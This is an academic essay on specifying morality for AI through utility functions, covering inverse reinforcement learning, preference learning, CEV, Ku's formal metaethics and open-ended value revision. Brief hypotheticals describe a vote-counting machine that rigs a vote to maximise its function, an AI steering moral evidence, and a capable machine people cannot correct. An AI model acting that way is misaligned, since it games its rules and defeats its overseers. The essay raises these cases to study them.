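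Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned from demonstrations on a grid with several rewarding areas. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a teaching demonstrator also visited the others. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot lost less reward after the teaching demonstrations than after the expert ones. It learned best when it expected the human to be moderately reliable, since it learned nothing if it expected random behaviour and could not distinguish between many reward functions if it expected perfect behaviour.

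*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents an exponentially faster way to solve such games exactly, which also works when the human isn't fully rational. But the game is a poor model of moral learning because it assumes that θ never changes and that the human knows θ. A person usually knows whether she prefers staples, but Alice had £20 and didn't know how much she owed to distant strangers, so she could not have taught a robot the answer.

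### Why behaviour does not settle the values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a problem that remains even if the person knows exactly what she wants. They model a person as two parts: a reward function, and a planner that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. A machine observes only the behaviour they produce together.

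Suppose another Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which only one possible pair of cards in Bob's hand can beat, and she can call his bet or fold. She calls. At least three descriptions fit:

| How Alice chooses | Value to her of calling | Value to her of folding | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option she values more | 1 | 0 | Calls |
| Takes the option she values less | −1 | 0 | Calls |
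| Calls regardless of her values | 0 | 0 | Calls |

A helpful machine should help her win if the first description is right and help her lose if the second is right. If the third is right, nothing the machine does matters to her.

Watching Alice play more hands doesn't help identify her values, because the ambiguity remains even if the machine already knows what she would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. We can still assign a value of 1 to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else, reverse both the values and the planner, or use a planner that ignores values. For any reward function, some planner makes it fit her behaviour. Similarly, changing the signs of both β and *U* in the Boltzmann formula leaves every probability unchanged.

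When several explanations fit equally well, we usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives Alice's behaviour, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour alone. The three descriptions in the table come close to that minimum, because each adds only a few instructions to a program for her behaviour. If we had a realistic account of Alice's values and biases, reversing both parts would give another account almost exactly as short.

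They also argue that a realistic account would be much longer than the three in the table, because it would have to include many facts about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and a good theory of bias might make the realistic account shorter. But its mirror image would get shorter too, so we still could not use simplicity to determine whether Alice wants to win.

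A very general format makes the problem worse. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that, even if we assume people are perfectly rational, some function of whole histories will fit any behaviour. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, their behaviour fits a function that gives 1 to that sequence of purchases and 0 to every other. Functions of histories can express the value of keeping a promise, but a machine can learn such a function from behaviour only if its designers first restrict which functions it considers.

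### Assumptions about people

People infer each other's values all the time, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational and which goals are likely. They call these normative assumptions. For example, if we assume that people get what they value more often than they would by chance, we can reject the second and third descriptions of Alice.

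But Alice might instead be in love with Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. If she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the winning cards, she will also call. She is as rational as the Alice who wants money, but she has the opposite goal and a different belief about his hand. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how she reaches her decision. The Alice who wants money estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the Alice who loves Bob estimates it from his manner and calls if it is below 50%. This method works only if we can tell which process in her brain represents the chance of winning.

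*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes a broader assumption, resource rationality, which holds that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. A machine that assumes this can learn goals from failed plans and give more weight to decisions that people made after careful thought. The assumption also counts against the anti-rational Alice, since she would have to work out the best option only to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann had doubted that such a programme could be carried out, and objected that it assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution. That objection applies to theories that explain biases by what helped our ancestors, but it applies less to a model that only includes the time and effort that thinking takes.

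Armstrong later planned his own method. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the assumptions and the machine does most of the inferring. The central assumption is that a preference is a comparison in someone's mental model of the world, such as "I wish I were rich instead of poor". These comparisons are part of how a person thinks, so they can differ between two people who behave identically.

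The method first identifies such partial preferences and their strengths. A person has only a few in mind at any moment, so the method also includes those she would form if asked short hypothetical questions that don't put her in an unusual state of mind. It then extends each partial preference to all possible worlds, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Preferences about preferences change the weights. Suppose someone wants to keep her money with a strength of 3 and to give it away with a strength of 2, but also wants to be more generous. If that wish doubles the weight of giving, giving outweighs keeping by 4 to 3.

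The method removes preferences that rest on false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because she wrongly thinks it will make her happy and respected, the function includes happiness and respect but not the relationship. The method doesn't correct bad values, so a bigot's function will be bigoted. Armstrong also leaves open how to combine different people's functions and how to treat preferences that refer to themselves. He expects that people who learn what they "really" prefer will often reject the answer because a machine imposed it.

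*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and suggests there may be a cleaner way to combine them. With a real person, the harder step may be extending her preferences to new worlds. Someone who values pleasant experiences may have no idea which physical systems have them. When a reader raised this example, Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve the problem, and said the solution should come from working out what the concepts in people's mental models refer to.

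### Utility functions for patterns of cells

The methods so far assume that we know whose values to learn. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to avoid this assumption. He models the world as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells like the one in the Game of Life. He calls any pattern of states on a finite set of cells a structure, and treats every structure as a possible agent.

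To find what a structure *s* at time *i* wants, Oesterheld imagines that someone put it there to maximise a utility function *u*. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(u\mid s,i)=\frac{P(s,i\mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s,i)}$$

$P(u)$ is higher for simpler functions. $P(s,i\mid u)$ is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise $u$ would choose this structure at that time. $P(s,i)$ is the probability of the structure, averaged over all functions.

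Suppose there are a thousand possible structures and two candidate functions. One function rewards keeping a certain block of cells switched on and has a prior probability of 1%. The other gives every history the same score and has a prior probability of 99%. The structure we observe is one of the ten best at keeping the block on. An agent with no goal would pick it with a probability of 1/1,000, but an agent that wanted the block on would pick it with a probability of 1/10. The probability that the structure "wants" the block on is then about 50%. If 500 structures were equally good at keeping it on, the probability would be about 2%. Similarly, we don't normally say an object wants to increase entropy, because entropy increases almost everywhere anyway.

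A structure's welfare in a history *h* is the average of *u*(*h*) under these probabilities, and the value of the history is the sum over all structures at all times:

$$V(h)=\sum_i\sum_s\sum_u P(u\mid s,i)\,u(h)$$

This is preference utilitarianism without any prior decision about who is alive, conscious or a person. Oesterheld relies on the assumption that structures that don't pursue anything have mostly constant utility functions, which make no difference when comparing histories. But the sum covers every finite set of cells, so it counts a creature once by itself, again with a neighbouring cell included, and so on. Some rule would have to prevent this double counting.

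Nobody can compute the sum, even for a simulated grid. Oesterheld acknowledges that it may also be infinite, and that trivial structures with trivial preferences might dominate it. He sets aside the problem of a common unit. Only the assumption in $P(s,i\mid u)$ that agents are roughly rational rules out the anti-rational interpretation. Under this assumption, a chess program that kept losing because of a bug would seem to want to lose.

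### Written and learned functions compared

A directly written function and the four proposals for learning one differ in what they can express, how they change and where their moral content comes from:

| Method | What it can express | How it adapts | Source of moral content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the function | Any ranking of histories that has a utility function | As its author planned, or by replacement | The author |
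| Dewey's value learner | Any weighted mixture of its candidates | By learning from evidence | The candidates and the rule for evidence |
| Cooperative game | Sums of rewards for single steps | The robot's estimate changes, but θ doesn't | The human who knows θ |
| Armstrong's synthesis | One person's preferences at about one time | Someone has to run it again | The person's mental comparisons and the rules for weighting them |
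| Oesterheld's sum | The total welfare of all structures | Different histories contain different preferences | Every structure that seems to pursue a goal |

Anyone who writes a utility function has to decide how much animals matter. In the cooperative game, they matter as much as the human thinks they do. In Oesterheld's sum, they matter to the extent that they behave as if they had goals, and the same rule gives some weight to thermostats. A designer who uses a learning method still settles the question by deciding what counts as evidence, and that decision may be harder to notice than a line in a written function.

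Learning is most useful for filling in detail. An author who knows that honesty matters still can't describe every case in which a true statement misleads, but a machine might learn to recognize such cases from many examples. Learning doesn't remove the limits of the format, though, because all four methods add or average real-valued utilities, so none can represent a ranking that puts graded rights violations strictly before welfare.

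### Preferences as moral data

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback was the most prominent method in 2024. People compare a system's answers, a program learns a reward function that predicts their comparisons, and developers train the system to score highly on that function. Kanwal and Tran found in 2026 that much of the safety literature still treats preferences as a target to infer from behaviour or feedback and then optimise.

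The standard model of such comparisons is the Boltzmann formula applied to two answers. If people choose answer A over answer B 75% of the time, the model gives A a reward about 1.1 higher than B's. It learns the same difference whether each person chooses A 75% of the time or three quarters of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. So if A is a joke that most people find funny and a minority find degrading, the learned function gives the joke the higher reward and treats the minority's choices as noise.

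*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three others, argues that a better model of choice would not be enough, because preferences are the wrong thing to align with. A preference records that someone ranks one option above another but not why, and a machine needs the reasons to predict what the person would endorse in a new case. Those reasons involve concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, which we can't observe directly in an option. To judge whether an act is helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the act makes it easier.

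They propose modelling human decisions in three stages. People evaluate the options by each value separately, weigh the values against each other where they can, and then decide. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may be able to complete the first stage but not the second. A learned utility function would give her a preference she never formed. Kanwal and Tran add that a person's short-term and long-term preferences may conflict, in which case the data don't show which the system should follow.

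Expected utility theory also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* therefore recommends that an AI system follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate those standards. Learned rewards would remain useful for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another. The system would not compare outcomes across tasks, which would remove its reason to steer a user towards tasks that are easier to do well.

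One reply is that people's moral judgements are data too. A rater may enjoy a flattering answer and still say that a blunter one is more honest, so a designer can ask which answer is more honest instead of which one the rater likes. This is better than asking only for preferences, and the negotiated standards would also have to come from what people say and accept. But the reply only partly answers the objection. If most voters in a segregated town sincerely judge that segregation is right, asking for their moral judgements gives the same result as asking for their preferences. Negotiation does better only if its rules give a say to the people whom segregation excludes.

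## Extrapolated volition and open-ended moral revision

A machine could try to predict what the voters of a segregated town would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, instead of learning from what they prefer or judge to be right today. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should make this prediction for all of humanity and act where people would agree. The proposal is usually called CEV.

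### What people would want

Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Fred has decided on A, but in another sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense his volition. To extrapolate Fred's volition, an AI starts with a model of his present mind and predicts what he would want after certain changes. CEV asks what people would want if they:

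- *Knew more*. Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- *Thought faster*. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- *Were more the people they wished they were*. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so his volition doesn't include it.
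- *Had grown up farther together*. The AI predicts how people would develop by talking to and influencing one another, not how each would develop alone.

The AI should also leave out any influence that people would not want it to count. This could distinguish the civil rights campaign from the arcade campaign, which no rule based only on ratings and costs could do. On reflection, voters might be glad that an accurate account of segregation had changed their minds, but sorry that a catchy song had changed their view of an arcade. CEV differs from the rule of undisturbed values because it is based on how people's values would develop under good conditions, rather than if left alone. A town that would never have given up segregation by itself might still give it up in the extrapolation.

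The further an AI extrapolates, the less its conclusions may resemble anything the person now believes. Yudkowsky calls this gap distance. At a short distance, the person would readily agree if someone explained the conclusion, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks friends should keep to short distances. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, their friends should accept that answer, because people predict each other badly and are too ready to interfere for someone's own good. He lets the AI go further because he expects it to predict better, but he gives its more distant predictions less influence over what it does.

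### Agreement, disagreement and moral growth

CEV acts where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and few people strongly object. Unlike in a majority vote, a mild, confused wish of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear wish of 10%. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if the majority's wish had a strength of 1 and the minority's a strength of 7, multiplying strength by percentage would give totals of 60 and 70. Any such calculation needs a common unit for the strength of different people's wishes, which CEV does not provide.

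Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky doesn't think this would justify urging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but thinks it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecake. Where the AI cannot predict what people would decide, it should keep their options open. If it can predict almost nothing, it should shut down safely.

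Yudkowsky expects more agreement than today's conflicts suggest, because many disagreements rest on factual mistakes, and because hatred between two groups cancels out while the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up. If people's wishes still conflicted, he would allow a small search among reasonable definitions of "want". If that search failed, the AI would have to accept that humanity doesn't want anything in this sense.

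The proposal allows for moral growth because Yudkowsky assumes that some practices that seem harmless now will one day look as bad as slavery. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. A machine with a fixed list of principles would preserve the mistakes of the people who wrote it, while a machine using CEV would predict what people will come to regret and act on that now.

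CEV could also replace itself. Yudkowsky calls it an initial dynamic, meaning a first procedure for finding out what procedure people want. People might choose a constitution, a legislature or no AI at all. He later decided that his rules about agreement might not belong in the initial dynamic, because if every change requires compromise, people would have to compromise even to drop that requirement.

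Leaving moral revision open-ended is also dangerous. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20% of people would care about fairness even after extrapolation. The other 80% might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, or might exclude the 20% from later decisions. He accepts that CEV could lead to this but refuses to add a bill of rights, because he expects he would get at least three of any ten rights wrong. The most he would allow is a "Last Judge", who looks at the predicted outcome and either approves it or switches the AI off. The judge's decision would be hard because a good future might also look horrifying. Yudkowsky suggests that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000.

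The initial dynamic covers only the people alive when it starts, and they decide whether to include chimpanzees later. So at first animals matter only as much as extrapolated humans would care about them. The people alive on one arbitrary date also get a special say over the whole future, as in Dai's example of a machine that fixes its list of people.

### A function that nobody has written down

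An entry in an online encyclopedia, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, turns the idea into a theory of what moral words mean. When someone asks what is right, she is asking about the output of a fixed logical function over possible states of the world. Nothing in the theory prevents the function from ranking whole histories instead. If *m*₀ is her present mind and *E* is the process of extrapolation, the function is

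$$u = E(m_0)$$

and future *F* is better than future *G*, as she uses the word, when *u*(*F*) is greater than *u*(*G*).

Arbital compares rightness with the number of apples on a table. Six apples have no "six" label attached, but counting them gives six. People can miscount, and a pill that made someone see seven would not add an apple. Suppose another pill would make a woman think it right to murder children. Her new mind, *m*₁, might lead to a function *E*(*m*₁) that ranks murder highly. But when she asks beforehand whether she should take the pill, "should" refers to *E*(*m*₀), the function for her current mind, under which murder is still wrong.

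Extrapolated volition works like the rule of initial values, except that it extrapolates those values first. A voter in the segregated town can therefore be wrong about segregation by her own standards, and can discover that she is.

A designer could use *E* to refer to a utility function without writing it out, just as "the number of grains of sand on this beach" refers to a number that nobody knows. The wiki of the LessWrong forum describes the initial dynamic as a way to generate the AI's utility function. Yudkowsky's own text leaves open whether the AI would have one, because extrapolated people might not want a machine that maximises anything. Also, if their wishes left some histories uncompared, the ranking would be incomplete, and no single function can represent an incomplete ranking.

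G. E. Moore's open question argument is a standard objection to definitions of this kind. If "good" meant "what we would want after extrapolation", it would be pointless to ask whether what we would want after extrapolation is good, yet the question seems a real one. Arbital replies that two descriptions can refer to the same thing even if it takes a long argument to see this. That makes the definition possible but doesn't show that it is true. Someone who thinks torture would be wrong even if her own extrapolated self approved of it still has a reason to reject the definition.

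*E* also has to distinguish arguments that teach people something from arguments that merely change their minds. Arbital's example of the second kind is a rotating pattern of pixels that effectively hacks a human brain. The theory uses whatever test of a valid argument the person would endorse, so people with different standards get different tests. The function is fixed only for one person at one moment. Two people can therefore both be right about what is "right", in their own senses of the word, and want incompatible futures.

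### June Ku's formal version

June Ku has tried to define such a function mathematically. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. Ku's later outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), describes how to derive a single ranking from those brains.

The AI begins by finding a decision algorithm that matches what happens in each brain. Let *T* be the change that physics produces in a brain state *b*, let *f* translate brain states into beliefs, desires and choices, and let *D* be the decision algorithm. Ku's requirement amounts to

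$$f(T(b)) = D(f(b))$$

Suppose *f* translates the brain's present state as "wants tea and believes the kettle is on the left", and *D* turns this into "reach left". Then *f* must also translate the brain's next state as "reach left". Several algorithms might pass this test, so Ku prefers those that compress the brain's workings well, explain as much as possible, have coherent probabilities and pursue their own goals sensibly. The last preference is a normative assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann say such methods need. It counts against interpreting Alice as someone who tries to lose at poker and always fails.

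The AI then simulates all the ways the person might continue to think and develop, and combines the resulting utility functions. A continuation counts for more if it is likely, if it satisfies the person's own standards for what to value and how to decide, and if she remains recognizably the same person. Ku treats changes that come from noise or mere association as distortions. When a reader asked how to tell one person's bias from another's taste, Ku answered that each person's own higher-order standards determine this.

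To compare people's utility functions, the AI translates each one from the person's concepts into the things in the world those concepts refer to. A social welfare function then selects something like a centre of gravity among them.

Another reader noticed that Ku's method ranked outcomes but not lotteries, and Ku agreed that the functions would probably have to range over them. The same reader pointed out that the compromise depends on how finely the model divides outcomes. For example, if the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs on which they disagree, splitting one outcome into two equivalent ones counts some disagreements twice. Ku's first version takes the division as given.

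In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku says that a practical AI would use approximations but would still need an accurate concept of what it is approximating. This is a good reason to attempt a full definition, but nobody could run it to check how close an approximation came.

### Whether reflection converges

CEV needs people's wishes to become more alike as they learn and reflect, or at least to overlap. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai lists six views of what morality might be, all of which he finds plausible. They have very different consequences for CEV:

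| Dai's alternative | Consequence for extrapolation |
|---|---|
| 1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings come to share those values | Almost any starting point leads to the same values |
| 2. There are such facts, but they motivate only part of each mind | People share moral values but keep personal ones as well |
| 3. There are only facts about how to turn emotions and intuitions into consistent preferences | Each person has a correct answer, which may differ from other people's |
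| 4. There are no such facts, but each person's reflection settles down | Each person has an answer, but no outside standard makes it correct |
| 5. Reflection depends on accidents, such as a cup of coffee beforehand | Even one person may have no single answer |
| 6. There are no normative facts at all, even about rationality | No way of extrapolating is the rational one |

Dai places Yudkowsky's view at the third alternative, or perhaps the fourth. Neither implies that different people would agree, so one commenter on Dai's essay added the assumption that humans' resulting preferences would substantially overlap.

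The fifth alternative is a problem even for a single person. Suppose an AI runs a thousand simulations of her reflection, and 550 conclude that animals matter while 450 conclude that they don't. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI should treat this as unpredictability and keep her options open. Under Ku's proposal, it should combine the thousand results into one function, which would give animals some intermediate weight. So the two versions of extrapolation can require different actions even when the AI starts from the same brain and predicts the same thoughts.

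Forethought argues in *Convergence and Compromise* that reflection probably would not bring most people to the same view. People today agree about goods such as health partly because health is useful for almost any purpose. With better technology, a life that maximises pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss, while a life that satisfies as many preferences as possible would look quite different. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two people who start together and walk in any direction are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

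If there are objective moral facts, people might discover them and still not act on them. The correct view might seem alien, and someone who expected it to change her motives might prefer not to learn it. CEV partly avoids this difficulty, because the AI acts on what it predicts people would conclude on reflection, without waiting for them to reflect. But the AI could then act on conclusions that hardly anyone alive would accept.

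Forethought sees little reason to expect different people to reach the same views through reflection if there are no objective moral facts. To do so, even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brain produce it most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple principles, and how far to move from their starting views.

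Even a small chance of disagreement on each question can make complete agreement unlikely when there are many such questions. If two people answer ten questions randomly and independently, with three plausible answers to each, the chance that they agree on all ten is 1 in 59,049. If shared human psychology gives them a 90% chance of agreeing on each question, the chance of complete agreement rises to about 35%. The argument therefore depends on how strongly human nature inclines people towards the same answers, which nobody has measured for reflection on this scale.

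Forethought distinguishes three possibilities: almost no convergence, convergence among humans but not with aliens or AIs, and broad convergence among humans, aliens and AIs. CEV is best suited to the second. Forethought considers this the least likely, because shared human preferences seem too weak to determine so many details. If something about the world led people to one view, it would probably lead aliens and AIs to it too.

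But Forethought asks about a stricter kind of agreement than CEV always needs. Two people may disagree about which of a billion blissful experiences is best and still agree that nobody should destroy the Earth. Yudkowsky thinks people would probably want CEV to provide emergency first aid to civilisation without deciding their future for them. Forethought's argument is therefore much stronger against maximising a single extrapolated function than against using extrapolation to prevent disasters.

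People whose views never converge could also trade. One group might turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while total utilitarians settle the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought considers compromise more promising than complete agreement, but warns that compromise can fail if a few people hold all the power or if groups extort each other.

### The specification trap

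Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that no fixed statement of values is enough to keep a machine aligned with human values as it becomes more capable and autonomous. The argument covers utility functions, learned rewards and written principles, and it has three premises.

One premise comes from David Hume, who observed that facts alone never imply what ought to happen. Records of people's choices therefore don't show which choices they ought to make, and any normative assumption that connects the records to what people ought to choose is itself a moral commitment.

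Another premise is Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism, which holds that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure, so there is no correct set of weights to discover. A machine can keep several objectives separate instead of adding them up. Spizzirri replies that the machine must still choose one action, which will require weights, an arbitrary pick or a person's decision.

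The remaining premise, which Spizzirri calls the extended frame problem, is that a capable machine changes the world for which its designers wrote its values. Suppose they train it to obtain users' consent, which they define as explicit approval. The machine later becomes a trusted companion, and its users approve things they would have refused from a stranger. Explicit approval then no longer shows that consent is free of manipulation, but the original specification requires only explicit approval.

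Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies undermine each other. Collecting more data about people's choices helps only if those choices express consistent values, which pluralism makes doubtful. Keeping several objectives separate works only while they retain their meanings, which a machine may change as it changes the world. New data doesn't solve this, because people express their new choices in the old concepts.

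The premises are weaker against utility functions in general than against the functions people can write. Pluralism rules out a complete ranking, but a set of functions can represent an incomplete one, and people also have to act when their values conflict. A function of complete histories already assigns a value to the history in which companions manipulate their users. But a designer with limited time and concepts could not have written that function, so the third premise is a serious practical problem. Spizzirri doesn't claim to have proved that every closed approach must fail.

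Spizzirri's remedy is to keep the specification open. Through continuing contact with people and with the results of its own actions, the machine would revise both its objective and the concepts it uses to interpret that objective. A specification is closed if both are fixed. Retraining every hour doesn't open it, because the machine still pursues a fixed target between updates.

People can read and amend written principles more easily than a learned reward function. In Constitutional AI, for example, developers write principles in ordinary language, and the model criticises and revises its own answers according to them. Spizzirri still counts this approach as closed. A written instruction to be both helpful and harmless doesn't specify what the model should do when the two conflict, so training creates a hidden weighting that isn't in the text. Amending the text doesn't necessarily reveal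 or correct that weighting.

CEV falls between the two categories. It would be closed if an AI extrapolated humanity's wishes once and then maximised the result forever, but largely open if people's later wishes could rewrite the procedure and its concepts. Spizzirri would still object that somebody has to choose the initial procedure, and that philosophers who believe in constructing morality through rational procedures disagree about which one to use.

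Openness has its own risks, since a machine's values might drift or someone might manipulate it. Spizzirri considers these risks more manageable because people can watch the values develop and can intervene, as they do with children. But people may not be able to overpower a very capable machine that is developing badly, as parents usually can with a child.

### Revising values as little as possible

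In 2026, a researcher suggested a constitutional mechanism as an alternative to final principles of the kind Muehlhauser and Helm's genie demands, and worked out rules for revising an AI's values. The AI would protect the conditions for moral reflection and oppose irreversible decisions and domination by any single agent. It would record every moral revision so that people could examine and undo it, and would leave room for groups to live by values that most others find unconvincing. It would be forbidden to manipulate people's reflection.

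Within these limits, the AI would change its credences in different value systems no more than new evidence requires. If $p_i$ is the old credence in system *i* and $q_i$ the new one, it chooses the new credences that satisfy the evidence and minimise

$$\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

This quantity, the relative entropy, is 0 if nothing changes. Suppose the AI has credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three views about who matters, and new evidence requires the last two to total 0.8:

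| View | Old credence | Smallest change | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans matter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Animals that can suffer matter too | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| All living things matter | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| Relative entropy | – | 0.193 | 0.209 |

The smallest change keeps the last two views in their old ratio of 3 to 2, because the evidence didn't favour either over the other. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives the same answer if the evidence is four times as likely on each of those views as on the first. The equal split spreads the credences as evenly as the evidence allows, but it discards whatever the AI had learned about the last two views.

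The arithmetic is easy once someone has decided that the evidence requires a value of 0.8. The proposal treats people's preferences, expressions of suffering, thought experiments and research on consciousness as moral data, but it gives no method for turning a thought experiment into a number. An AI that could influence this conversion could steer the result while following the formula exactly. The proposal therefore calls for independent checks and a record of where each piece of evidence came from. Like the town's learning function, the method also cannot add a moral idea that is missing from its list.

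*Writing morality as a general and adaptable utility function over possible futures* contrasts its mechanism with CEV, in which an AI simulates people's reflection and adopts the result. Under the mechanism, people would do the reflecting themselves, perhaps forever, and the AI would never receive a final function to maximise. The contrast is partly unfair to Yudkowsky, who also wanted the AI to leave undecided questions open and expected people to replace CEV. The more important difference is that CEV relies on predicted reflection, while the mechanism relies on actual reflection. An AI predicting people's reflection might foresee a regret before they did any damage, whereas people reflecting for themselves may take centuries to notice the mistake. But people who have argued their way to a conclusion understand it, and they can object if the AI has misunderstood them.

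The proposal's guaranteed minimum of welfare resembles the bill of rights that Yudkowsky left out. The proposal also forbids excluding any being that already counts morally. These rules would protect the minority in Yudkowsky's example from an unfair majority. But if he is right that anyone who writes ten rights will get at least three wrong, the rules will also protect some mistakes.

"Writing morality as a general and adaptable utility function over possible futures" describes a trade-off between fidelity, plasticity and uncertainty. If an AI's detailed values are fixed, any errors in them persist. If its values can change freely, they may drift until nobody today would recognise them as moral. Vaguer values tolerate more mistakes, but they also rule out fewer bad futures. The paper favours correction along the way, as with a rocket to Mars, which would miss if engineers could set only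 its initial direction. The comparison is imperfect because the engineers know where Mars is. The mechanism is meant only to keep society within a safe region, and people may disagree about where that region ends.

### Whether a procedure is one more function

Any procedure for revising values favours some histories over others. For example, it ranks a future in which people continue to debate above one in which a tyrant forbids debate. We could define a utility function by assigning 1 to every history in which people follow the procedure and 0 to the rest. It also seems that somebody must choose the procedure by some standard, and that standard by another, and so on. Spizzirri objects to settling conflicts between values with higher-order preferences because this regress either continues forever or ends in an arbitrary choice.

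Yudkowsky begins with people's present standards. Someone can ask what she would call wisdom if she knew more, then ask what that wiser self would call wisdom, and continue until the answer stops changing. This avoids the circular definition of wisdom as whatever she would call wisdom if she were wiser.

Moral revision may stop in different places for different people. Suppose *w* is the weight someone gives to simple principles over intuitions, and each round of reflection changes it to 3*w*² − 2*w*³. A person who starts at 0.45 moves to about 0.43, then 0.39, and eventually approaches 0. Someone who starts at 0.55 moves to about 0.57, then 0.61, and approaches 1. Each ends up with standards they approve of when judging by those same standards. Yudkowsky accepts that the initial choice of procedure might affect the outcome in this way, provided the result is a good place to live.

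The constitutional proposal has rules for revising values and rules for revising those rules. Its author compares them to the terms of a Taylor series, which approximates a curve by adding smaller and smaller corrections, and suspects that the first few levels matter most. But the first few terms of a Taylor series are generally reliable only near the starting point, and the proposal is meant to last into the distant future.

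One answer to the objection is to accept that the procedure is another function and defend it by what it ranks highly. Because it ranks fair debate above tyranny, it can leave the moral status of fish to later generations, unlike a function that gives fish a fixed weight. The regress is no reason to prefer the fixed weight, because whoever chose it also had to start with some standard. Later people can at least correct the procedure's starting point, if its protected rules allow it.

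The other answer is that following a procedure differs from maximising a function that describes it. Suppose a machine counts the votes on moral questions, and expects one party to win today's vote and then rig the next two. A function that subtracts 1 for each rigged vote gives −2 if the machine counts honestly and −1 if it rigs today's vote to keep that party out. A machine that maximised this function would therefore rig today's vote, although the procedure requires an honest count. A more elaborate function could rule out the cheating, as declining weights did for lying. So the procedure can still be written as a utility function, but telling a machine to maximise the number of fair votes is not the same as giving it the procedure.
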